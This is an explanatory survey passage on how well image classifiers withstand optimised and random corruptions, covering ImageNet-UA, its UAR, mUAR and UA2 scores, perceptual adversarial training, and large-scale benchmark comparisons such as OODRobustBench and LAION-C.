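Corruption benchmarks add fog or snow at random, while ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks search for the small change most likely to cause an error. In ImageNet-UA, a benchmark by Kang and colleagues, an attacker arranges fog or snow, which can be plainly visible, to make the classifier fail. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversarial training helps much more against most optimised effects than against random ones, but fog is again an exception.

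### Turning an effect into an attack

An ordinary corruption program draws random numbers and uses them to alter a photograph. In ImageNet-UA, the attacker sets those numbers instead. If δ stands for all of them, the altered image is

x′ = A(x, δ)

where A is the program that draws the effect. The program has to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in any of the numbers changes the image smoothly and at a rate that can be calculated. PGD can then adjust the numbers step by step, as it does with pixels in an ordinary attack. In the 2019 version, the attacker picks a wrong label at random for each image and spends 200 steps pushing the classifier towards it.

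The fog attack uses the same diamond-square algorithm as ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C adds a random amount to each new point of the cloud pattern, but here the attacker chooses the amounts. The first amounts shape large patches of fog and the later ones shape the wisps, so the attacker can thicken the fog wherever that is most likely to cause an error.

For snow, flakes appear at random positions, and the attacker controls their brightness and direction. The flakes can fall at different angles, while those in an ImageNet-C picture all fall at the same angle. Gabor noise covers the image with small striped patches that fade out at their edges, and the attacker adjusts properties such as the direction of the stripes.

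The JPEG attack has little in common with the JPEG corruption, which only saves a picture at low quality. JPEG files store each small block of an image as a sum of waves. The attacker changes the strength of each wave by at most ε and then decodes the file. This makes it an ℓ∞ attack on the compressed file rather than on the pixels.

Elastic warping gives each pixel the colour of a nearby point that the attacker chooses. Kang and colleagues smooth these displacements with a blur about three pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels move together and the picture bends instead of breaking up. They adapted this attack from earlier work, while the other four were new.

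### Random and optimised snow

Optimised snow can be fainter than random snow and still cause more errors. In the 2019 examples, the flakes became less intense during optimisation. A later revision of the paper by Kang and colleagues gives the percentage accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random and with optimised settings.

| Effect | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 0.1 |
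| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Gabor noise | 47.7 | 0.9 |

The network's accuracy on clean images is about 75%, so random snow of this kind barely lowers it. The standard ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested reached only 32.5% on the much heavier snow in ImageNet-C.

The damaging patterns would rarely arise by chance, for example in real snowfall. In a separate comparison averaged over several effects, a gradient-free search through 1,000 settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%. These tests are more useful for assessing security and learning about a network than for estimating its accuracy in bad weather.

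### How UAR and mUAR work

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are difficult to average. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with networks trained against the attack in question. Their adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy against attack A at size ε that they achieved by training on A itself. The unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) of a network is

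UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. A score of 100 means that it does as well overall as networks that practised on that attack. The mean score, mUAR, covers the six attacks that are meant to be unforeseen:

mUAR = [ UAR(ℓ1) + UAR(elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(fog) + UAR(snow) + UAR(Gabor) ] / 6

An ℓ1 attack limits the total change to the colour values. The average leaves out ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks because most defences train on them.

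At the mildest of the six attack sizes, a network trained against the attack stays within about three percentage points of ordinary clean accuracy. At the most severe, either its accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people. Testing at only one size can mislead; for example, one ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warping well until the warping became strong.

The next table shows the calculation of mUAR for a ResNet-50 trained with the augmentation method AugMix. The second column is the average of the six ATA values. Kang, Sun and colleagues publish these values in their code library, *advex-uar*, so that others can calculate the score without training against every attack. The last column is the average accuracy that the network's UAR implies.

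| Attack | Average ATA | UAR of AugMix | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 23.1 |
| Elastic | 67.1 | 38.8 | 26.0 |
| JPEG | 59.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Fog | 74.9 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Snow | 68.2 | 24.7 | 16.8 |
| Gabor | 61.5 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

For fog, the six ATA values are 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9 and 64.7, which total 449.6. The AugMix network's UAR of 28.6 means that its six accuracies total 28.6% of that, or 128.6, an average of 21.4%. The six UAR scores total 139.3, so mUAR is 139.3/6, or 23.2.

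### Forty-eight models against eight attacks

Kang and colleagues trained 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks (the six above plus ℓ∞ and ℓ2). During training, they drew the size of each attack at random between zero and that network's maximum. The table shows results for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, with ℓ2 radii converted to the 0 to 1 colour scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against ℓ∞ | UAR against ℓ2 | mUAR |
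|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| ℓ2, 4.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

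Training with even the smallest ℓ∞ radius more than doubles mUAR and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. mUAR peaks at radii of 4/255 and 8/255, then falls to 31.8 at 32/255, although the network trained at 32/255 scores 88.1 against ℓ∞ attacks. Testing only against ℓ∞ attacks would therefore not reveal the drop in mUAR.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a large ℓ∞ radius makes the network specialise in ℓ∞ changes. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the fall in mUAR. The ℓ2 network with a radius of 18.8 is less accurate on clean images than the ℓ∞ network with a radius of 32/255, but its mUAR is almost 19 points higher.

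The best ℓ2 network scores 50.7, so it protects against unfamiliar attacks about half as well as training on each of them would. It improves substantially on elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, none of which looks like an ℓ2 change. Fog is the only attack on which it doesn't improve substantially. Training on small pixel changes therefore doesn't teach a ResNet-50 to classify images correctly in fog, although it can learn to do so. When trained on optimised fog, it still classifies 64.7% of images correctly at the strongest setting.

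The best radius here is also far larger than the best radius for random corruptions, which was at most 0.1 in ℓ2 on ImageNet-100.

Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together barely helped. At each step, Kang and colleagues attacked every image both ways and trained on whichever version caused the higher loss. The best mUAR this achieved was 50.9, and it took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone. Combining ℓ∞ attacks with elastic warping in training was harmful. A network trained only on elastic warping of up to 8 pixels scored 91 against that attack, while one also trained on ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255 scored 43.

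Some methods improved mUAR without adversarial training, though by much less. AugMix scored 23.2, compared with 13.2 for a standard ResNet-50 tested in the same way. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, rose from 13.4 to 19.0 after additional training on about a billion images. These networks had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the comparison with the 48 adversarially trained networks is not exact, but AugMix scored lower than even the network with the weakest ℓ∞ training.

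### Protection against one attack can weaken another

The same researchers had run a smaller experiment a few months earlier. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 against 32 attacks, covering five types (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG and elastic) at six or seven sizes each.

Training on strong elastic warping generally improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against every other type of attack. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against the rest. This held at every radius where ℓ∞ training helped at all, so the result doesn't depend on how one pairs ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii.

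Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of sizes can easily distort such a comparison. When they deliberately picked uneven ranges from their own results, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they had in the full data.

### The revised benchmark

The later revision replaced most of the attacks and the scoring. It also appeared under a new title and with a new first author: Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, describe eighteen new attacks. With elastic warping, the set has nineteen. Eight count towards the score:

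- Snow, JPEG, Gabor noise and elastic warping, in revised forms.
- Pixel, which averages the colours in blocks and lets the attacker control the effect block by block.
- Wood, which lays rings like wood grain over the image.
- Glitch, which greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with coloured polygons.

Fog is now one of eleven extra attacks, which developers may use for tuning. The revised score therefore excludes fog, the only effect on which ℓ2 training had failed.

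The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength on the full ImageNet. Unlike mUAR, it is not scaled by ATA, so the two scores are not comparable. The table gives the percentage accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for three ResNet-50s.

| Attack | Standard | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
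| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversarial training improve accuracy on most of the attacks, but the networks still misclassify most images. Kang and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, although its lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% accuracy and the ℓ2 network 10.2%.

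People could still recognise most of the attacked images, even though the classifiers' accuracies were low. Choosing from a list of labels, they were right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the hardest attack for them, with 80.2% correct.

The revision covers networks from 2023 or earlier, and some of the best had no adversarial training. DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, had a UA2 of 27.7, compared with 25.8 for a smaller transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. But DINOv2's score may be too high, because the ImageNet-UA attacks rely on PGD and a better search might find many more errors. An ordinary PGD attack of 4/255 left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, but the stronger AutoAttack reduced that to zero.

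### Random and optimised effects rank networks differently

The revision also compares UA2 with ImageNet-C and with random versions of UA2's effects. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. Mixup, one of the augmentation methods, blends pairs of training images and their labels.

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy on random effects (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
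| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| ℓ2, 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The two adversarially trained networks perform worst on ImageNet-C and on the random effects, but best on the optimised effects. The same programs draw the random and optimised effects, so the reversal comes from the search for damaging settings, not from the choice of effects.

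The adversarially trained networks do poorly on random effects because they are less accurate even on clean images. The standard network classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 54.5% for the ℓ∞ network and 56.1% for the ℓ2 network. On random effects, the ℓ2 network keeps 77% of its clean accuracy and the standard network keeps 73%. Both adversarially trained networks were also trained with large perturbation radii, and networks trained with smaller radii do better on ImageNet-C.

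A good score on optimised snow is therefore no evidence that a classifier will work well in ordinary snow. The first two columns are the relevant ones when choosing a network for a camera in bad weather. The third is relevant if an attacker may alter the scene, and every network here does badly on that test.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of training on one kind of change after another, a developer could try to train on every change that people would hardly notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed this under the name perceptual adversarial training (PAT). They measure how visible a change is by d, the LPIPS distance that Kireev and colleagues later built on. The attacker maximises

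L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The second term is zero while the altered image x′ stays within the limit ε, and grows as x′ moves beyond it. During training, λ rises from 1 to 10 over the steps of the attack, increasing the penalty for exceeding the limit. To save time, Laidlaw and colleagues don't force the final image back inside the limit.

An initial study tested whether LPIPS tracks what people see. Participants looked at an original and an attacked image for one second each and judged whether the two were the same. Across several types of attack, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance.

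The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100. The last row counts only images that a network classifies correctly under all five attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 81.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| ℓ2 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Spatial warping | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| Recolouring | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
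| All five | 0.5 | 12.3 | 32.5 |

PAT uses none of these five attacks in training, yet its accuracy against all of them together is more than double that of ℓ2 training. The improvement comes from warping and recolouring. Against the other three attacks, PAT is slightly worse than ℓ2 training.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report average accuracies of 46.4% for PAT and 31.5% for ℓ2 training against attacks that each network had not trained on. This comparison overstates PAT's advantage, because the ℓ2 average appears to include the perceptual attack, against which the ℓ2 network scored 0.5%. On the four attacks that were new to both networks, PAT averages 48.6% and ℓ2 training 39.2%. PAT is also far from robust to all perceptual changes, as the strongest perceptual attack in the study reduces its accuracy to 2.4%.

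The advantage was smaller again when Kang and colleagues tested PAT on a 100-class version of the revised ImageNet-UA. PAT had a UA2 of 26.2, against 25.0 for the best ℓ2 network in their results table (the main text gives 22.6 for the best ℓ∞ or ℓ2 network). Adding variation regularisation, which penalises a network when two attacked copies of an image produce different outputs, raised PAT's score to 29.5 but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

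On random corruptions, Laidlaw and colleagues report a relative mCE (lower is better) on ImageNet-100-C of 0.37 for PAT, 0.41 for ℓ2 training and 0.55 for standard training. Low accuracy on clean images makes a network's relative mCE look better, and the PAT network's clean accuracy is 16.5 points below the standard network's. Even by this measure, PAT is slightly worse than standard training on the weather corruptions, at 0.60 against 0.56. In the test by Kireev and colleagues, a perceptually trained network classified fewer corrupted ImageNet-100 images correctly than a standard one.

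### Newer attempts

Combining methods has worked well on the CIFAR-10 version of the revised benchmark. PixMix, which mixes training photographs with fractals and other patterned pictures, has a UA2 of only 15.0 alone but raised the score of an ℓ∞-trained network from 41.4 to 47.4. Another method, meta noise generation (MNG), reached 51.1 by training a second network to produce noise that prepares the classifier for several ℓp attacks. In their main text, Kang and colleagues compare this with 21.4 for an ℓ2-trained network, but their appendix lists an ℓ∞-trained network at 39.8, so the gain over the stronger baseline is about 11 points.

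MNG does worse when the attacks differ more. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested several methods on CIFAR-100 against an ℓ∞ attack and an attack that shifts colours across the whole image. MNG kept 30.3% accuracy against the colour attack but only 4.7% against the ℓ∞ attack. RAMP, another defence against several attacks, had the opposite problem, with 25.5% against the ℓ∞ attack and 2.9% against the colour attack.

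Their explanation concerns g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For the network to resist ℓ2 attacks, g must be short, and for it to ignore colour shifts, g must have no component in the colour directions. But the network must still respond to whatever distinguishes the classes, which may partly involve colour.

Suppose that the useful direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate is a colour shift, and that a network with gradient g recognises the object only if g · u is at least 1. The shortest such gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, but it leaves the network sensitive to colour shifts. The shortest one that ignores colour is (0, 1.25), which makes the network 25% more sensitive to ℓ2 attacks.

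Xie and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by using separate parts of the network for different types of attack. Their method, TaFD, uses a small classifier to predict the type of attack from an image's frequencies, then sends the image to the part trained for that type. It keeps 13.6% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 37.4% against colour attacks. TaFD trains on known types of attack, so these results don't show how it would handle a new one.

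Purification uses a second model to clean each image before it reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification handles unfamiliar types of attack better than adversarial training. But a cleaning model trained on CIFAR-10 did much worse on CIFAR-100. Some of this work also uses "unseen" narrowly. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the unseen threats are ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on a defence tuned for ℓ∞, and these differ from ℓ∞ attacks much less than fog does. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) combines purification with adversarial training and also tests against spatial warping.

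A developer can also expect some unforeseen attacks and prepare to update the network quickly. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a network against one attack, then briefly retrained it whenever a new one appeared. Retraining on the new attack alone tends to weaken resistance to the old one. They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move the network's output scores, so they added a penalty on that movement.

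Adding the penalty to the training procedure raised accuracy against the worst of ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks by about 5.5 points. The experiments also covered the eight main ImageNet-UA attacks. Penalising the movement caused by plain random noise took less computation than searching for the worst change. It improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks in the first round of training, but was not enough to preserve resistance to old attacks during later updates.

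## Comparisons across many models, including recent large ones

Controlled experiments on adversarial training usually compare a few networks. Other researchers have tested dozens or hundreds of already trained networks to look for trends. These comparisons cover more architectures and much larger training sets, but the networks differ in several ways at once, so a trend rarely has one obvious cause.

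### Two measures on the same corrupted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models, including 635 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii and 56 trained adversarially on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The benchmark covers 23 dataset shifts, which are ways test images can differ from training images. Fifteen are the usual corruptions. The other eight, four for each dataset, are sets of unmodified images, such as newly collected photographs or artworks.

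Li and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack for each shift. For fog, ordinary accuracy is the share of foggy images that a network labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it labels correctly after an attacker changes those foggy images further, within the limit used in training. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for four CIFAR-10 networks. "Shifted" is the average of the mean accuracy on the 15 corruptions and the mean accuracy on the four sets of unmodified images.

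| Network | Clean | Shifted | Clean, attacked | Shifted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training with generated images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-18, RLAT with AugMix | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck, a set of compressed networks | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

RLAT is a form of adversarial training, but Kireev and colleagues chose its small perturbations to improve accuracy on corrupted images. The RLAT network is more accurate on shifted images than both networks above it, yet an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on those images almost always succeeds, so a network can be accurate on corrupted images without resisting attacks on them.

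### Where corruptions depart from the trend

For each shift, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the networks' scores on clean images to their scores on shifted ones. Under most shifts, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation between networks (R² above 0.9), both when the scores measured accuracy and when they measured attack resistance. On CIFAR-10, however, neither measure on clean images predicted the other on shifted images.

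The linear trend between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones is weaker for noise, fog and contrast loss. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker networks, the fit worsened for these corruptions and for glass blur and frost. Most of the networks that depart from the trend are the best ones, which also vary most in how they were trained. A developer choosing between two good adversarially trained networks therefore learns little about their accuracy in fog from their accuracy on clean images.

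For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was about 0.84 among adversarially trained networks and close to zero among standard ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise lowers the accuracy of standard networks by widely varying amounts, and that adversarial training reduces this variation. The comparison is rough because they took the results for standard networks from an earlier study that had transformed the accuracies before fitting the line. A group of networks with a high R² can also still do worse than another group, because R² measures only how predictable the scores are.

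The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks lost an average of 18 percentage points of attack resistance under dataset shift. The average loss was only 9 points under Gaussian noise, but 30 in fog and 32 at reduced contrast. Fog and reduced contrast also lower these networks' accuracy the most. One Wide ResNet lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, although three other networks trained with the same method had no such collapse. Networks that combined adversarial training with AutoAugment also lost more resistance than usual under noise.

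Li and colleagues conclude that networks more resistant to attack lose more resistance on shifted images, which is true in percentage points but not as a proportion. The Wide ResNet in the table keeps 63% of its attack resistance on shifted images, while the least resistant network in the paper's main comparison keeps 58%.

They also extended the fitted lines to estimate that a network that resisted every attack on clean images would resist attacks on only 66% of shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% of shifted ImageNet images. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in resistance on clean images comes with a gain of about one point on foggy images. The best ImageNet network resists attacks on just under 60% of clean images, so these ceilings assume that the lines stay straight far beyond the data.

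Resistance to unforeseen attacks is harder to predict. Li and colleagues tested six such attacks: one with a larger radius, one with a different norm, two limited by LPIPS distance, one that recolours images and one that warps them. On CIFAR-10, resistance to the ℓ∞ training attack correlated with resistance to recolouring, but barely with resistance to warping or to one of the LPIPS attacks. Two Wide ResNets of the same size had similar accuracy under the training attack, at 53.5% and 53.8%. Under the six unforeseen attacks, the one trained with plain PGD averaged 27.9% and the one trained with AT-HE averaged 46.2%.

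All 396 ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark used a radius of 8/255. The benchmark therefore cannot show how the radius affects accuracy on corrupted images, although changing only the radius shifted CIFAR-10-C accuracy by almost nine points in Kireev and colleagues' experiments.

### Scores on the public leaderboards

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has separate leaderboards for resistance to attack, measured with AutoAttack, and for accuracy on corruptions, measured on datasets such as CIFAR-10-C. The table gives some of its corruption scores for individual networks, in per cent.

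| Test set | Network | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CARD-Deck | Compressed networks | 96.6 | 92.8 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2, 0.5, extra images | 95.7 | 88.2 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞, 8/255, extra images | 92.2 | 82.8 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.8 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-B, a vision transformer | Method designed for corruptions | 81.4 | 67.6 |
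| | ResNet-50 | NoisyMix augmentation | 76.9 | 53.3 |
| | ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.7 | 39.5 |
| | WideResNet-50-2 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 68.6 | 36.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the standard network ranks last of 17, nine points behind even the large network trained at 8/255. This result looks better for adversarial training than the controlled experiments, where a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 only matched its standard counterpart. But the larger network also had extra training images and CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one photograph into another, and the leaderboard has no standard network with the same advantages.

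Li and colleagues list three WideResNet-70-16 networks, all trained at 8/255, that isolate the effect of extra training images. Extra real photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and accuracy on shifted images from 67.0% to 73.2%. Generated images gave smaller gains, to 88.7% and 70.7%. In both cases, accuracy rose about as much on shifted images as on clean ones.

Extra training data does not seem to remove adversarially trained networks' weakness in fog. Croce and colleagues report accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the strongest fog: 74.4% for a standard network, and 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The network at 31.1% was also trained on extra unlabelled images.

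Only one network on the ImageNet-C leaderboard was trained against ℓp attacks, a WideResNet-50-2, and it ranks above only AlexNet. Its accuracy on corrupted images is 53% of its accuracy on clean images, compared with 51% for the standard ResNet-50, so its lower score reflects lower accuracy overall. The comparison slightly favours the WideResNet-50-2, because it is the larger network.

Neither corruption leaderboard has an entry from after 2022, while the attack leaderboards run to 2024. More recently, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that the first layers of a network respond most consistently to corrupted images early in training and then become less stable. Resetting those layers to an earlier state partway through training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%, and a better training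 recipe brought it to 46.5%. Both improved accuracies are higher than the 41.1% that discrete adversarial training reached.

### Large adversarially trained networks

The adversarially trained ImageNet networks of 2023 are much more accurate than the ResNet-50 that did very badly in the 2020 test. The table shows OODRobustBench results, in per cent, for networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Swin is a vision transformer that works on small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network.

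| Network | Clean | Shifted | Clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.9 | 34.4 | 43.6 |
| ViT-B | 72.8 | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Swin-B | 76.2 | 42.6 | 56.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.7 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Swin-L | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 |

The adversarially trained Swin-L classifies more clean images correctly than a standard ResNet-50. Lost clean accuracy caused most of the deficit in the 2020 test, so networks like this Swin-L could well beat a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The table doesn't show whether they do, because its shifted score gives half the weight to four sets of unmodified images, some of them chosen because earlier networks misclassified them. A fair test would also need a standard Swin-L, which would probably be more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one.

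Architecture affects accuracy on shifted images beyond its effect on clean accuracy. ViT-B is less than two points ahead of ResNet-152 on clean images but more than five points ahead on shifted ones. This fits the earlier result that discrete adversarial training helped a vision transformer on ImageNet-C far more than it helped a ResNet-50.

Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match web images with their captions, are now a common starting point for classifiers. Neither corruption leaderboard includes an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP. CLIP's accuracy on corruptions without such fine-tuning is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning would help, because a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images starts from a much higher accuracy and could lose more of it.

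### Model size, data size and data quality

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. None was trained against ℓp attacks, and twelve are versions of CLIP. "Adversarial" in the title refers to changes made without access to the model: random colour shifts, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, objects moved to new backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and the artworks and other renditions of ImageNet-R. The study's "adversarial fine-tuning" means training on images with masks, without searching for the most damaging change.

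The score is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model parameters. But larger models also tend to have more data (the correlation between the two sizes is 0.59), so the researchers fitted both together:

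attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

By this formula, ten times as much training data corresponds to a gain of only half a point. But two versions of BEiTv2-B, a vision transformer, differ by much more. They have the same design, but one was trained on about 14 million images and the other on 1.2 million. The formula predicts a difference of 0.5 points, while the measured difference was 5.3 points overall and 2.8 on ImageNet-C. The formula describes the 36 models as a group and is a poor guide to how more data would affect any one of them.

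Data quality can matter more than quantity. DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest overall rate at 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images. The next table compares the attack success rates of four large CLIP models on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities (lower is better).

| Training data | Images (billions) | Severity 1 | Severity 5 | Average |
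|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 0.4 | 10.4 | 51.6 | 28.9 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 | 8.5 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| DFN-2B | 2.0 | 6.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| LAION-2B and COYO (EVA-02) | 2.0 | 5.4 | 29.6 | 15.4 |

Training on the quality-filtered DFN-2B dataset gives better results than training on the larger MetaCLIP set, but the order reverses on heavy geometric masks. Under the strongest circular mask, the figures are 87.7% for DFN-2B and 77.3% for the full MetaCLIP set. The researchers suspect that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

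The study describes the four models' architectures as identical and attributes the differences among the models to their data. That is doubtful for the best model, EVA-02, which is a modified transformer with its own pretraining. Its lead of almost seven points over DFN-2B could come from its architecture, its pretraining or its data.

### Whether the corruptions are still unseen

ImageNet-C can't test how a model handles unfamiliar corruptions if the model was trained on images with the same corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this has happened with models trained on web datasets such as LAION, whose smaller version has hundreds of millions of images.

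Searching LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms easily turned up similar noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. Recent models' scores plateaued on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C, a new set with six highly artificial distortions. These include rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines and covering it with stickers.

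The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's representations of two image collections. The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The second argument is the weakest, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The search shows that such images exist in LAION, but not how common they are or whether any are as degraded as severity 5. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* suggests nearly the opposite, that typical training sets lack noise, blur and weather effects. It found that more training data reduced errors much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Both views could be partly right if web collections contain many mildly degraded photographs and few severely degraded ones.

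Training on a set of distortions can raise a model's accuracy on them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on ImageNet photographs with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. But such exposure cannot explain all of the success of web-trained models. Without this fine-tuning, the best of 58 models matched or beat the best human participants on most of the distortions, which the models had probably never seen.

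Most adversarial training uses only CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images, so the corruptions are still largely new to the resulting networks. ImageNet-C is therefore still a reasonable test of whether an adversarially trained network handles corruptions better than the same network with standard training. It is much less informative for comparing that network with CLIP, whose lead may come partly from noisy and blurred photographs in its training data.

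### From synthetic corruptions to unmodified photographs

Deployed classifiers face changes that corruption programs don't imitate, such as new camera angles and unusual backgrounds. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven sets of unmodified images. Robustness to the synthetic changes at best weakly predicted robustness to the natural ones.

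The study separates two quantities. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test images, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones, and β the trend line for standard models, which predicts acc₂ from acc₁. Then

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

relative robustness = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f′ is the model f after some treatment, such as adversarial training. In an invented example, a standard network scores 76% on clean images and 40% on shifted ones. After adversarial training it scores 65% and 35%, and the trend line predicts 30% for a network with 65% clean accuracy. Its effective robustness is +5 points, but its relative robustness is −5, so the standard network is still the better one to use.

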